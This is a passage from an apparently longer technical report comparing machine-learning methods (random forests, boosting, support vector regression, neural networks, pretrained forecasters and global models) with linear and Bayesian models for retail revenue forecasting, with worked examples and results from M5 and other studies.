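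A modeller can fix this in a DLM by adding a predictor that equals 1 only in promoted holiday weeks. Its coefficient would be 8 and could drift like any other. But she must first suspect that the interaction exists. Ten yes-or-no predictors have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and she has to estimate every coefficient she adds from the same 104 weeks.

A decision tree does not need such a hint. The algorithm tries every cut on every predictor and keeps the one that most reduces the variance of revenue within the two resulting groups. The four revenue figures have a variance of 78. Cutting on promotion reduces the average variance within the groups to 53, and cutting on holiday reduces it to 29, so the algorithm cuts on holiday first. It then cuts each group on promotion, and the four final groups, called leaves, match the data exactly.

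This search can fail because it evaluates only one cut at a time. If the four figures were 100, 108, 108 and 100, neither cut alone would reduce the variance, so there would be no basis for making the first one. Noise is a more common problem. A leaf's forecast is the average of the weeks in it, and the leaf for promoted holidays would contain two weeks. If revenue varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5, the average of two weeks has a standard deviation of 3.5, which is large relative to an interaction of 8.

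### Random forests

A random forest reduces this noise by averaging many trees that differ from one another. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, describe the standard algorithm, which for 104 weeks of revenue works like this:

1. Draw 104 weeks at random with replacement, so that some weeks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Choose a third of the predictors at random, and find the best cut using only those.
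3. Repeat step 2 in each new group, with a fresh random third each time, and stop cutting a group once it has fewer than 5 weeks.
4. Send the week to be forecast down the tree according to its predictor values, and average the revenue of the drawn weeks in the leaf where it lands.
5. Grow 500 trees in this way and average their forecasts.

The numbers 5 and 500 and the random third are the defaults of a widely used R package. In symbols, with $M$ trees, and with $L_m(x)$ as the set of $N_m(x)$ drawn weeks that share a leaf with the new week $x$ in tree $m$:

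$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m(x)}\sum_{t\in L_m(x)} y_t$$

If three trees in a random forest have leaf averages of 118, 121 and 127, the forecast is their mean, 122. The forecast can never exceed the highest revenue in the training data, which is a weakness when revenue is growing.

Averaging cancels only the errors that the trees don't share. If each tree's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the forest's error is:

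$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\sigma^2$$

With 500 trees whose errors each have a standard deviation of 10, the forest's error has a standard deviation of 7.8 if the correlation between the trees' errors is 0.6, and 5.5 if it is 0.3. This is why the algorithm leaves out two thirds of the predictors at each split, which makes each tree a little less accurate but the trees' errors less similar.

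In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) introduced the method and tested it on 19 classification tasks. The forest made fewer errors than its individual trees on every task, for example 17.2% against 34.0% on one set of simulated waveforms. He also proved that the error settles towards a limit as the number of trees grows, so growing too many wastes only computing time. In another test, with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 predictors that each carried very little information, the forest's error came close to the lowest achievable. An ordinary regression would have had about as many coefficients to estimate as training cases. These tests support the claim about handling many predictors, but none involved forecasting.

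Each tree in a random forest leaves out about a third of the cases, and Breiman uses those cases to estimate the error without a separate test set. This estimate is unreliable for revenue forecasting because, when the cases are weeks, it has the same flaw as a test on shuffled data.

### Boosting

Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the promotion example, it starts from the average, 110, which leaves errors of −10, −4, 0 and 14.

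Suppose each tree can make only one cut. The first tree cuts on holiday, lowering the forecast by 7 in other weeks and raising it by 7 in holiday weeks, which gives 103, 103, 117 and 117. The second cuts on promotion and moves the forecasts by 5 in either direction, to 98, 108, 112 and 122. These are the same forecasts as the additive regression's, and no further tree with one cut can improve on them, because the remaining errors average zero on both sides of any cut. If each tree can make two levels of cuts, the first tree fits all four figures. The depth of the trees therefore limits how many predictors can interact.

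Forecasters usually add only a fraction of each tree's correction, often a tenth. With two-level trees, the errors in the example then shrink by 10% per tree, to 0.5% of their original size after 50 trees. On noisy data, smaller steps make it less likely that one odd week will shape the forecast. But boosted models, unlike random forests, can overfit if they have too many trees, because later trees increasingly fit noise. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) reports a comparison on four public retail data sets, in which the tuned LightGBM models had between 500 and 1,000 trees, depending on the data.

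AdaBoost, an earlier form of boosting, reweights the training cases after each tree instead of fitting the errors directly. Breiman suspected that AdaBoost behaves much like a random forest in its later stages.

### Support vector regression

Support vector regression (SVR) ignores small errors altogether. Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, define its loss for an error $\xi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as:

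$$|\xi|_\varepsilon = \max(0,\ |\xi| - \varepsilon)$$

With a tolerance of 2, an error of 1.5 costs nothing and an error of 5 costs 3. For a linear rule $f(x) = w'x + b$, the algorithm chooses the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_t |y_t - f(x_t)|_\varepsilon$$

The first term favours small coefficients, and $C$ sets how much weight errors beyond the tolerance get relative to that term. The additive regression in the promotion example misses every figure by exactly 2, so its errors add no penalty at this tolerance. It is the only additive rule for which this is true.

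Fitting the interaction takes a curved rule. One way to get it is to add a column for every product of predictors, but the number of columns soon becomes impossible. Smola and Schölkopf calculate that products of seven pixels in a small image of 784 pixels would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ columns. A kernel avoids this. The algorithm never uses the columns themselves, only a measure of similarity between each pair of weeks, and a kernel function calculates that similarity directly from the original predictors. The forecast for a new week $x$ is then:

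$$f(x) = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \alpha_t^*)\,k(x_t, x) + b, \qquad k(x_t,x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bracket is the weight of past week $t$, and $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical weeks, 0.61 for weeks $\sigma$ apart and 0.14 for weeks $2\sigma$ apart. Suppose $b$ is 105 and only two past weeks have nonzero weights, 30 and −20. If a new week is $\sigma$ from the first and $2\sigma$ from the second, its forecast is 105 + 30 × 0.61 − 20 × 0.14, or 120.5.

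Weeks with errors smaller than the tolerance have a weight of zero, so the forecast depends only on the other weeks, called "support vectors". Every weight lies between $-C$ and $C$, which limits the influence of any single unusual week. The forecaster has to put the predictors on comparable scales first. Otherwise a discount percentage that runs from 0 to 100 would dominate a holiday indicator that is 0 or 1.

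SVR's main drawback for a large retailer is computing time. The grocery chain's 93,600 weekly figures form 4.4 billion pairs. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) left kernel methods out of its comparison of forecasting methods for computational reasons.

### Neural networks

The simplest neural network for forecasting is a feed-forward network that reads lagged revenue, meaning the figures for the last several weeks, along with predictors such as promotions. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs with weights and, in the most common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. One such unit is enough for the promotion example. If $P$ and $H$ equal 1 in promotion and holiday weeks and 0 otherwise, this formula gives all four figures:

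$$\hat y = 100 + 6P + 10H + 8\max(0,\ P + H - 1)$$

The last term is zero unless both are present. A network's formula comes from training, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network may fit the data with a quite different formula from this one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman used a network with five layers of 32 units. If it reads 12 past values, it has about 4,700 weights, or 45 for each week of the grocer's record for one category in one store group.

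There are three ways to forecast 12 weeks ahead, which Würfel, Han and Kaiser (2021) describe in *Online Advertising Revenue Forecasting*. The first is to train a separate model for each horizon, which takes a lot of computation when there are many horizons. The second is to train a one-step model and use its forecasts as inputs for later steps, but then early errors carry forward, and the model also needs forecasts of every predictor whose future values are unknown. The third is to train a single network that outputs all 12 weeks at once, which usually requires a more complex design.

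A recurrent network reads the weeks in order and keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what it has read:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

The vector $x_t$ contains the revenue and predictors for week $t$, and training sets the weights $U$, $W$ and $b$. Like the state vector of a DLM, the summary $h_t$ carries the past forward in a short list of numbers, but its elements have no assigned meanings such as the growth rate. The summary changes with every new figure, while the weights stay fixed until someone retrains the network.

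The Temporal Fusion Transformer combines a recurrent network with attention, which takes a weighted average over past time steps, with weights that depend on the data. A forecast for next Monday can therefore draw directly on earlier Mondays. Würfel and colleagues used the model to forecast the daily income of 42 news publishers from Google AdSense, which places advertisements on websites. The model handles separately the inputs known in advance (here, the day of the week), those known only up to the present (page views and clicks), and those that are fixed (the publisher's country and subject). A single model for all the publishers used 90 days of a publisher's data to forecast up to 30 days ahead.

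The 42 publishers came from a database of more than 400. The team kept publishers from 15 developed countries and dropped those that went more than ten days in a row without revenue or averaged 5 dollars a day or less. The study therefore shows how the method works for publishers with fairly steady revenue.

### Pretrained forecasters

A company can also use a pretrained forecaster instead of training its own model. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested three. TimesFM has 200 million parameters and read up to 512 past periods of each series. Chronos-Bolt is a faster variant of Chronos, which converts numbers into symbols and predicts the next symbol as a language model predicts the next word. Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has only 28 million parameters.

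These models differ in how they use a retailer's plans. Chronos-Bolt used only past sales in the study, so it could not anticipate a promotion. Timestral accepts planned prices and promotions as inputs. TimesFM has an add-on that fits a linear model to the planned predictors, then uses the network to forecast the remaining errors. In the promotion example, the linear model would give 98, 108, 112 and 122, and the network would have to forecast the errors of 2 without information on which weeks had promotions. A company that takes this route avoids training a model but loses some of the automatic search for interactions.

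### One model for many series

Global training, in which one model learns from all the series, works with any of these algorithms. Montero-Manso and Hyndman turn each series into a table in which each row holds several consecutive values and the value that followed. They scale each series by its average change, as MASE does, so that large series don't dominate, then stack the tables and fit one model to all of them. With 12 past values per row, each of the grocer's 900 pairs of category and store group yields 92 rows, which makes 82,800 rows in all. A linear regression with an intercept fitted to the stack has 13 coefficients, while separate regressions for each pair have 11,700 in total.

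This works well even for very simple models. On 617 monthly series from a forecasting competition, one linear regression on the last 25 values was more accurate than standard methods fitted to each series, including ARIMA, which needed about 1,600 parameters. The series covered many different subjects, so similarity between them can't explain the result.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single model can reproduce the forecasts of any collection of separate models, even when the series behave differently. The model must use enough of each series' history, because that history shows how the series behaves. Soup and ice cream might have equal revenue in each of the last four weeks of September. A model that uses only those four weeks has to give them the same forecast, but one that uses a full year can forecast them differently.

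The proof shows that a good global model exists. Why a forecaster is likely to find it is a matter of overfitting. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, there are $K$ series with $N$ independent observations each, and the method chooses from $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible rules or combinations of rules. With probability $1-\delta$, the expected error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by less than:

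$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

A forecaster who picks one of three models for each of the grocer's 900 pairs is choosing from 3⁹⁰⁰ combinations. With 92 observations per pair and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.077, but it falls to 0.005 if she picks one model for all pairs. A global model can therefore be far more complex than any of the separate models and still have the better guarantee. The real advantage is smaller, because the calculation assumes that the series are independent, and grocery categories share customers and holidays. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's experiments, separate models likewise tended to fit the training data better but lose more of that accuracy on new data.

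Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, studied the same question on simulated series, where they knew the true pattern. The table gives errors for two of their experiments with many short series that follow the same pattern. The error measure is a variant of MAPE that divides each forecast error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

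| Method | Yearly pattern, 24 points per series | Chaotic equation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one per series | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Linear regression, global | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Feed-forward network, global | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Recurrent network, global | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| LightGBM, global | 5.2% | 0.9% |

For the yearly pattern, global training cut the linear regression's error by more than a third, while the errors of the four global models differed by only 0.3 points. A separate model for each series could also reach an error of 4.9%, but only if its sole input was the same month of the previous year, so global training made up for not knowing the right form of model. With the chaotic equation, the choice of algorithm mattered much more than global training. Weekly revenue consists largely of a level, a season and promotions, so it is probably closer to the yearly pattern, though strong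 interactions would make it more like the chaotic equation.

Separate models have an advantage when the series are long and differ from one another. Hewamalage and colleagues found that the best separate model had an error about 5% lower than the best global model when the series had different linear patterns. The two approaches were almost equal on long series that followed the same pattern.

Many forecasters compromise by training one model for each group of series. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025) used 46,841 daily series of hygiene products from 446 stores in southeast Europe, and found that separate tree models for each of 27 product groups did better than one model for all of them. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) offers the explanation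 that a single model ignores groups of series that are useful mainly for forecasting each other. This can't be the full explanation, because Montero-Manso and Hyndman improved their forecasts of monthly series from another competition by dividing them into ten groups at random. Random groups have nothing special in common, so some of the gain must come from the extra flexibility of having ten models. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses the data to choose the groups, and adds a penalty for each additional model.

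A globally trained model can also forecast sales for a new shop. Pavlyshenko trained a model on Rossmann drugstores, with predictors such as average past sales, holidays and the distance to the nearest competitor. For one store, the error was 5.3% with three days of its own history and 7.1% with two years. This shows that most of the information the model needed came from the other stores, though a single store can't show that less history is better. The linked models in the grocery study also pass information between series, but the modeller decides what to pass.

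### Lags, tuning and data

Random forests, boosted models and SVR treat each row of the table separately and ignore the order of the weeks, so the forecaster has to supply past values as predictors. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's LightGBM models, the lags are never shorter than the horizon. For a forecast 12 weeks ahead, the newest revenue figure in a row would be from 12 weeks before the forecast week. Including revenue from the same week of the previous year removes the first 52 weeks of each series from the training data, which would leave the grocer with half its rows.

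Hobor and colleagues went much further. They averaged past sales, prices and promotions over weeks, months and years, adjusted prices for inflation, counted competitors within a kilometre of each store, and used a selection algorithm to discard predictors that didn't help. The forecaster still makes assumptions, because a predictor for the same week last year builds in a yearly season as a seasonal wave does in a DLM, but she no longer has to specify how the predictors combine.

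The settings also need tuning, such as the depth of the trees, the number of boosting rounds and the tolerance in SVR. Iyer and Dabbeeru tried one change at a time on early data and kept it only if it lowered the average error, over three fits with different random starts, by a set margin. They did not have the computing budget to do this for every method, so they tuned LightGBM and one neural network and left the Temporal Fusion Transformer and the pretrained models untuned. Hobor and colleagues tuned their models on a random tenth of the data.

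The amount of data is the requirement that forecasters can do least about. Montero-Manso and Hyndman suggest that a linear regression on past values realistically needs 10 to 100 observations per coefficient. With one weekly series and 40 past values, the regression would need between 8 and 77 years of data. A retailer can get around this by pooling its series, but a company with one short revenue history would have to borrow series from elsewhere or use a pretrained model. A shortage of data can be hard to notice from the fit alone. Pavlyshenko's first random forest for store sales had an error of 3.9% on its training data and 11.6% on later data.

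## Accuracy on retail revenue, where there are many related series

Researchers compared linear models with neural networks on one retail series at a time before anyone trained one model on thousands of them. In *A comparative study of linear and nonlinear models for aggregate retail sales*, Chu and Zhang (2003) forecast total monthly retail sales in the United States. For each year from 1995 to 1999, they fitted each model to the previous ten years of data and forecast the next 12 months.

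Their main linear models were ARIMA, which forecasts from past values and past forecast errors, and a regression with a straight-line trend and a fixed effect for each calendar month. They built one neural network on the regression's inputs, one on raw past sales, and one on past sales seasonally adjusted with the Census Bureau's program. For the networks on past sales, they tried 70 designs and kept the one with the lowest error on the last two years before the test. The table shows MAPE in each test year.

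| Year | ARIMA | Network, raw sales | Network, adjusted sales | Monthly regression | Network, regression inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.70% | 1.46% | 1.52% | 1.01% | 0.98% |
| 1996 | 1.61% | 2.16% | 1.80% | 1.76% | 1.76% |
| 1997 | 1.83% | 1.56% | 1.55% | 1.41% | 1.15% |
| 1998 | 1.77% | 1.75% | 1.45% | 1.26% | 1.10% |
| 1999 | 2.30% | 2.29% | 1.69% | 5.36% | 3.44% |
| Mean | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.60% | 2.16% | 1.68% |

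ARIMA and the network trained on raw sales were equally accurate on average. Seasonal adjustment lowered the network's error to 1.60%, probably because ten years of data include only ten Decembers, which is very little data for estimating the Christmas peak. ARIMA was still the most accurate model in 1996.

The ranking depends heavily on 1999. Up to 1998, the average error was 1.36% for the monthly regression, 1.25% for the network on the same inputs, and 1.58% for the network on adjusted sales. Those results favored fixed monthly effects. Sales then grew much faster in 1999 than in previous years, and the regression's error rose to 5.36%. The later section on changing revenue patterns discusses this failure.

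Chu and Zhang report that the adjusted network's advantage over ARIMA is significant at the 5% level, though data from five test years can only just support that. Their rank test, applied to the five yearly MAPE figures, gives a 4.8% probability that chance alone would favour the network this much, or 9.5% if an equally large gap in ARIMA's favour also counts.

### The M5 competition

In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in 10 stores. They had data on prices, holidays and the days when shoppers could spend federal food benefits. They submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 combinations of product and store, and the organisers added these up to departments, categories, stores, states and the company total. This made 42,840 series at 12 levels. Each level counted for a twelfth of the score, so the one series of total sales had as much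 weight as all 30,490 product-and-store series together.

The strongest of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from averages of past sales that give steadily less weight to older days. Software picked the best version for each product in each store, and the organisers summed the forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues report that only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat this benchmark, and that fewer than half of all teams beat the naive forecast. Of the 415 teams, 249 beat exponential smoothing by more than 5%, 42 by more than 15% and 5 by more than 20%.

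Entrants could submit several sets of forecasts but had to choose one for the final evaluation. Of the 672 teams that had submitted at least one set that would have beaten exponential smoothing, 257 chose a set that did not. Makridakis and colleagues blame misleading scores in validation, the practice tests that teams used to compare their methods.

The winner averaged several LightGBM models. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that the winner beat exponential smoothing by 22.4% overall but by only 3.4% at the level of single products in single stores. Its margin across the other eleven levels combined must therefore have been larger than 22.4%.

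The way errors add up can produce such a pattern. Suppose the forecasts for 10,000 products each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 units, plus a shared error that makes them 0.1 units too low on average. Correcting the shared error would lower the RMSE for a single product by about 0.1%. In the total across products, the random errors largely cancel and have a standard deviation of 200, while the shared error adds up to 1,000, so the same correction would lower the RMSE by about 80%.

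*Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (2021) describes a method that used LightGBM for individual products and a neural network called N-BEATS for the top five levels of the hierarchy. The LightGBM models were then adjusted so that their summed forecasts came closer to those from N-BEATS. This could reduce accuracy somewhat on individual products, but it improved the upper-level forecasts enough to lower the overall error.

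The grocery chain forecasts whole categories in groups of stores, so the upper levels are the closer comparison, and boosted trees had most of their lead there. But some of the winning entry's margin is probably luck, because it was the best of 5,507 entries on a single 28-day period in 2016.

M5 also gives indirect evidence about Bayesian dynamic models, because its exponential smoothing benchmark is a close relative of a basic DLM fitted to each series separately. In a DLM with only a level and a constant discount factor, the estimate converges to the same weighted average that the simplest form of exponential smoothing uses. But the benchmark ignored prices and holidays and shared nothing between series, whereas the grocery team's models used planned discounts and could share their effects between series. M5 does not show how much of the gap those additions would have closed. *A white-boxed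 ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) reports that a state-space model, which belongs to the same broad family as the DLM, came 6th of 909 in the parallel M5 contest on uncertainty and had the best result for single products in single stores.

### Newer methods on nine data sets

In October 2026, Iyer and Dabbeeru compared LightGBM with methods that were new or did not yet exist at the time of M5. They used nine data sets from four retailers: M5, six product categories from the Chicago grocery chain Dominick's in the 1990s, breakfast foods in 77 American stores ("Frat" below), and Corporación Favorita. They forecast unit sales of each item in each store, 8 weeks or 28 days ahead, starting from each of four to six successive dates that they had not used for tuning. Like the M5 organisers, they summed the forecasts to higher levels and averaged the scaled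 errors over the levels. They weighted series by revenue except at Favorita, whose data contain no prices.

Their own contribution is a neural network that they call a world model. An encoder condenses the recent sales and prices of an item in one store into a list of numbers, the state $s_t$. A fitted function $f$ then combines the state with the retailer's plan $p_{t+1}$, meaning next week's price and promotions, to produce the next state:

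$$s_{t+1} = f(p_{t+1}, s_t)$$

The network computes each week's sales forecast from that week's state. As in a recurrent network, training determines this function, and the elements of the state have no assigned meaning.

The table gives the average scaled error over all levels, where lower is better. The seasonal naive forecast repeats sales from one season earlier.

| Data set | State-carrying network | LightGBM | Average of the two | TimesFM with plan | Chronos-Bolt | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Seasonal naive |
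|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.687 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 1.374 |
| Bottled juice | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.741 | 1.279 |
| Cheese | 0.502 | 0.532 | 0.477 | 0.612 | 0.765 | 0.600 | 1.187 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.357 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.476 | 0.569 | 0.457 | 0.677 |
| Soft drinks | 0.705 | 0.680 | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.976 | 0.815 | 1.001 |
| Snacks | 0.893 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 2.316 | 0.959 | 1.399 |
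| Frat | 0.490 | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.722 | 0.571 | 1.038 |
| M5 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.658 | 0.982 | 1.184 | 1.155 | 1.146 |
| Favorita | 0.428 | 0.448 | 0.403 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.901 | 0.662 |

The two tuned models were similarly accurate. The state-carrying network had the lower error on five data sets and LightGBM on four. Although the network's developers ran the comparison, they chose four of the six Dominick's categories because an early, untuned version of the network had done badly on them.

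The pretrained forecasters did fairly well for models that had never trained on the retailer's data. Given the planned prices and promotions, TimesFM beat both tuned models on the breakfast data and came within 3% of LightGBM on analgesics, but its error was 10% to 41% higher than LightGBM's on the other seven data sets. Timestral, the newest of the three, failed on the weekly data when given the planned prices and promotions. Its error on analgesics was 13.9 because the forecast was the mean of its output, a choice made in advance, and a few extremely high values dominated that mean. Neither the pretrained models nor the transformer were tuned, so the table probably understates what those methods can do.

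### Averaging two models

Iyer and Dabbeeru also tested a simple average of the forecasts from LightGBM and the state-carrying network. They split each data set's results into three groups (totals by store and above, single items, and totals over the whole forecast window), which made 27 cases. The average had the lowest error of the three forecasts in 22 of them. Over all levels, it was 2% to 6% more accurate than the better single model on every data set except snacks.

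The variance formula for random forests predicts gains of about this size when applied to two models instead of 500 trees. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them lowers the standard deviation of the error by 5%. So the two models probably made mostly the same mistakes, although they differed more in some totals. For M5 sales summed over the whole window, the error was 0.953 for LightGBM, 0.598 for the network and 0.589 for their average.

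The gain was less dependable on data from later dates. On the held-out last months of eight data sets, the average was the most accurate forecast for three, LightGBM for three and the network for two. The average was never the worst. Whether a change of settings lowered LightGBM's error in the tuning periods barely predicted whether it would do so in the next period, with a correlation of 0.05. For the network, the correlation was 0.29.

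One of their measures comes close to the grocer's problem of forecasting category revenue by store. They valued each error in a category's unit sales at the category's average price before the forecast window, then divided the total by actual sales valued at the same price. The average of the two models' forecasts had an error of 8.7% to 21.7% of sales, depending on the data set, and was the most accurate of the three forecasts on seven of the nine data sets. Because the price is fixed, the measure leaves out any error in forecasting price.

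### What the models need to know

Iyer and Dabbeeru retrained the models without a fifth of the items, then used them to forecast those items from their recent sales. The table shows how much the scaled error rose compared with training on every item.

| Data set | State-carrying network | LightGBM | LightGBM without item labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| Snacks | 0.012 | 0.162 | 0.013 |
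| Frat | 0.008 | 0.311 | 0.061 |
| M5 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| Favorita | 0.010 | 0.171 | 0.043 |

LightGBM's forecasts for the unfamiliar items came to between 66% and 93% of actual sales. Most of the error came from one predictor, the item's label, which the trees had used to tell products apart but which gave no information about items outside the training data. Removing the label fixed most of the problem but made LightGBM less accurate on familiar items in all five data sets. Even without the label, LightGBM was clearly less accurate than the network on four of the five data sets and level with it on M5.

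The test used existing products with recent sales, so it doesn't show how well either model would forecast revenue for a new product. A separate DLM for each product avoids this particular problem because the forecaster fits it to the product's own record, although a short record provides little data.

Having the retailer's plans affected accuracy more than the choice between the two tuned models. For single items in single stores, the two models' errors never differed by more than 7%. Changing LightGBM's inputs to show that nothing was planned raised its error by 41% on frozen entrees and on the breakfast data, but by less than 1% on M5. A model trained without promotion data would probably lose less accuracy, because it would not have learned to rely on them. Still, this is a reason for caution about comparisons in which only one model has the plans, such as trees against exponential smoothing.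 A DLM with planned discounts as predictors would have the same information as the trees.

Which model was more accurate also depended on the kind of product. LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the network for fast sellers and for products with frequent price cuts, in each case on six of the nine data sets. For products with less than 26 weeks of history, the network was clearly ahead on six and behind on one.

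With many series to pool, LightGBM gained little from more than two years of training data. On the six Dominick's categories, training on two years of data instead of one lowered its error by 4% to 12%. Using five years instead of two changed the error by about 3% at most, and raised it in two categories. The grocery team's 104 weeks of data would probably have been enough for a comparison with boosted trees.

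### A year ahead

Iyer and Dabbeeru repeated the test with a 52-week forecast horizon on the Dominick's categories and M5, using two test periods for each. In the version shown here, each model forecast the whole year at once.

| Data set | State-carrying network | LightGBM | Average of the two | TimesFM with plan | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.909 | 1.909 |
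| Bottled juice | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.726 | 0.858 | 1.493 |
| Cheese | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.677 | 0.798 | 1.395 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.547 | 0.803 |
| Soft drinks | 0.851 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 1.230 |
| Snacks | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.843 | 0.896 | 1.747 |
| M5 | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.796 | 1.813 | 1.064 |

The average of the LightGBM and neural network forecasts had the lowest error on five of the seven data sets, and LightGBM alone had the lowest on the other two, analgesics and soft drinks. In 72 paired comparisons of the two models, LightGBM was clearly more accurate in 24 and the network in 9. On M5, TimesFM with the plan was far less accurate than a forecast that repeated past sales.

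The network's errors grew when it used its own forecasts as inputs. In another version, each model forecast 13 weeks, treated those forecasts as actual sales, and then forecast the next 13. The network's error on cheese rose from 0.773 to 1.086, while LightGBM's fell slightly. When the network instead carried its state through the whole year without taking in any forecasts, its cheese forecasts came to 1.74 times actual sales. The state can't drift this way in the earlier DLM examples, because the forecaster fixes the rule that carries it forward, and a trend continues at its latest slope. That slope can be badly wrong after a year, but the forecaster can see and correct it.

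These results bear on the 2021 view that learning algorithms win mainly at short horizons. On the Dominick's categories, LightGBM's error was 32% to 55% below that of the seasonal naive forecast at 8 weeks and 39% to 55% below it at 52 weeks, so its lead did not shrink. On M5, its lead fell from 39% to 21%. However, the comparison favors LightGBM because it received the recorded prices and promotions for the whole year. A grocer would not know most of them that far ahead, and the seasonal naive forecast uses none of them. The test periods also overlap with weeks used for tuning.

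### Trees against deep learning

The 2025 comparison by Hobor and colleagues favoured tree-based models more strongly. They forecast daily sales of hygiene products over 26 weeks and scored the weekly totals. With a separate model for each product group, XGBoost had an RMSE of 4.8 units, and LightGBM was almost identical. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had an RMSE of 7.8, and two other neural networks, N-HiTS and N-BEATS, had RMSEs of 12.8 and 13.6. Forecasting the average of past sales gave 12.0.

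The trees had an easier task than the 26-week horizon suggests. They forecast one day ahead, using actual sales up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor and colleagues also tested the networks with daily updates and report that the errors were no lower, so the ranking may well hold for next-day forecasts. But they report no test of the trees at 182 days, so the figure of 4.8 is a poor guide to the accuracy a retailer would get when planning half a year ahead. The paper also lists the same eight figures for N-BEATS and N-HiTS in the test with one model for all products, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

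Sparse data may partly explain why the networks did poorly. The average series covered 727 days, and the store sold none of the product on 492 of them. Hobor and colleagues contrast this with the online fashion retailer Zalando, where researchers found that a transformer's error fell predictably as the training data grew. Weekly revenue for a whole grocery category has few zeros, so the networks might do better there. They would still take longer to train. In one test, XGBoost finished in 15 minutes, whereas the transformer needed about 74 hours for a single pass through the training data.

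*A systematic benchmarking pipeline for demand forecasting* also found XGBoost consistently more accurate than deep learning and hybrid models, and confirmed that it could handle the larger Rossmann data. These studies suggest that boosted trees are usually the most accurate method for retail series, although tuned networks can match them, as Iyer and Dabbeeru's did.

### A linear model with predictors

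Boosted trees lose much of their advantage when there is only one series. In *Forecasting Retail Sales in the Indian Market*, Dar, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) used 200 weeks of data on sales and on television, radio and online advertising spending. They trained four models on the first 160 weeks and forecast the last 40.

| Model | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 16.6 | 11.56% |
| Support vector regression | 19.5 | 11.66% |
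| Random forest | 21.7 | 13.99% |
| XGBoost | 27.7 | 15.21% |

ARIMAX is an ARIMA model with added predictors, here the three kinds of advertising. The version Dar and colleagues used works much like a DLM whose coefficients never change. It had the lowest error on every measure, but its lead over support vector regression was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), and Dar and colleagues report no such test against the tree methods.

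The result fits the earlier argument about pooling. With one series of 160 weeks, a forecaster can estimate three advertising effects reasonably well, but a method that must also learn the shape of each effect has little data to do so. The evidence is weak, though, because the study used one test period and gave every model the actual advertising figures for it. The advertising data also look unusual. Weekly television spending ranges from 12 to 296, with quartiles of 76, 153 and 229, and real budgets are seldom spread so evenly. The ranking may not carry over to an actual retailer.

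### Tests that include a Bayesian model

None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 tested a Bayesian dynamic model, and the grocery study tested only Bayesian dynamic models. The closest to a direct comparison is a master's thesis, *Bayesian Lasso for Retail Demand Forecasting* (van der Plas, 2021). It compared Bayesian regressions with XGBoost, random forests, exponential smoothing and a simple model related to ARIMA for forecasting daily sales at ten American jewellery stores.

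The basic Bayesian model had effects for the day of the week, the day of the month and the month of the year, and a trend whose slope could change every 30 days. Its priors pulled small effects towards zero, which limits overfitting when there are many of them. In a second version, each store's seasonal effects drew on those of the other stores. The table gives sales forecast errors relative to the basic model's, measured with a variant of MAPE that stays finite when actual sales are zero.

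| Model | One month ahead | Two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression, stores linked | 3% lower | 3% lower |
| XGBoost | 24% higher | about equal |
| Random forest | 21% higher | about equal |
| Exponential smoothing | 33% higher | 18% higher |

The Bayesian models were clearly ahead at the shorter horizon but lost most of that lead at the longer one, the opposite of what the 2021 view would suggest. For the number of transactions, the random forest was more accurate than both Bayesian regressions at two months. The trend is a likely reason, since a small error in its slope produces larger forecast errors the further it is extended.

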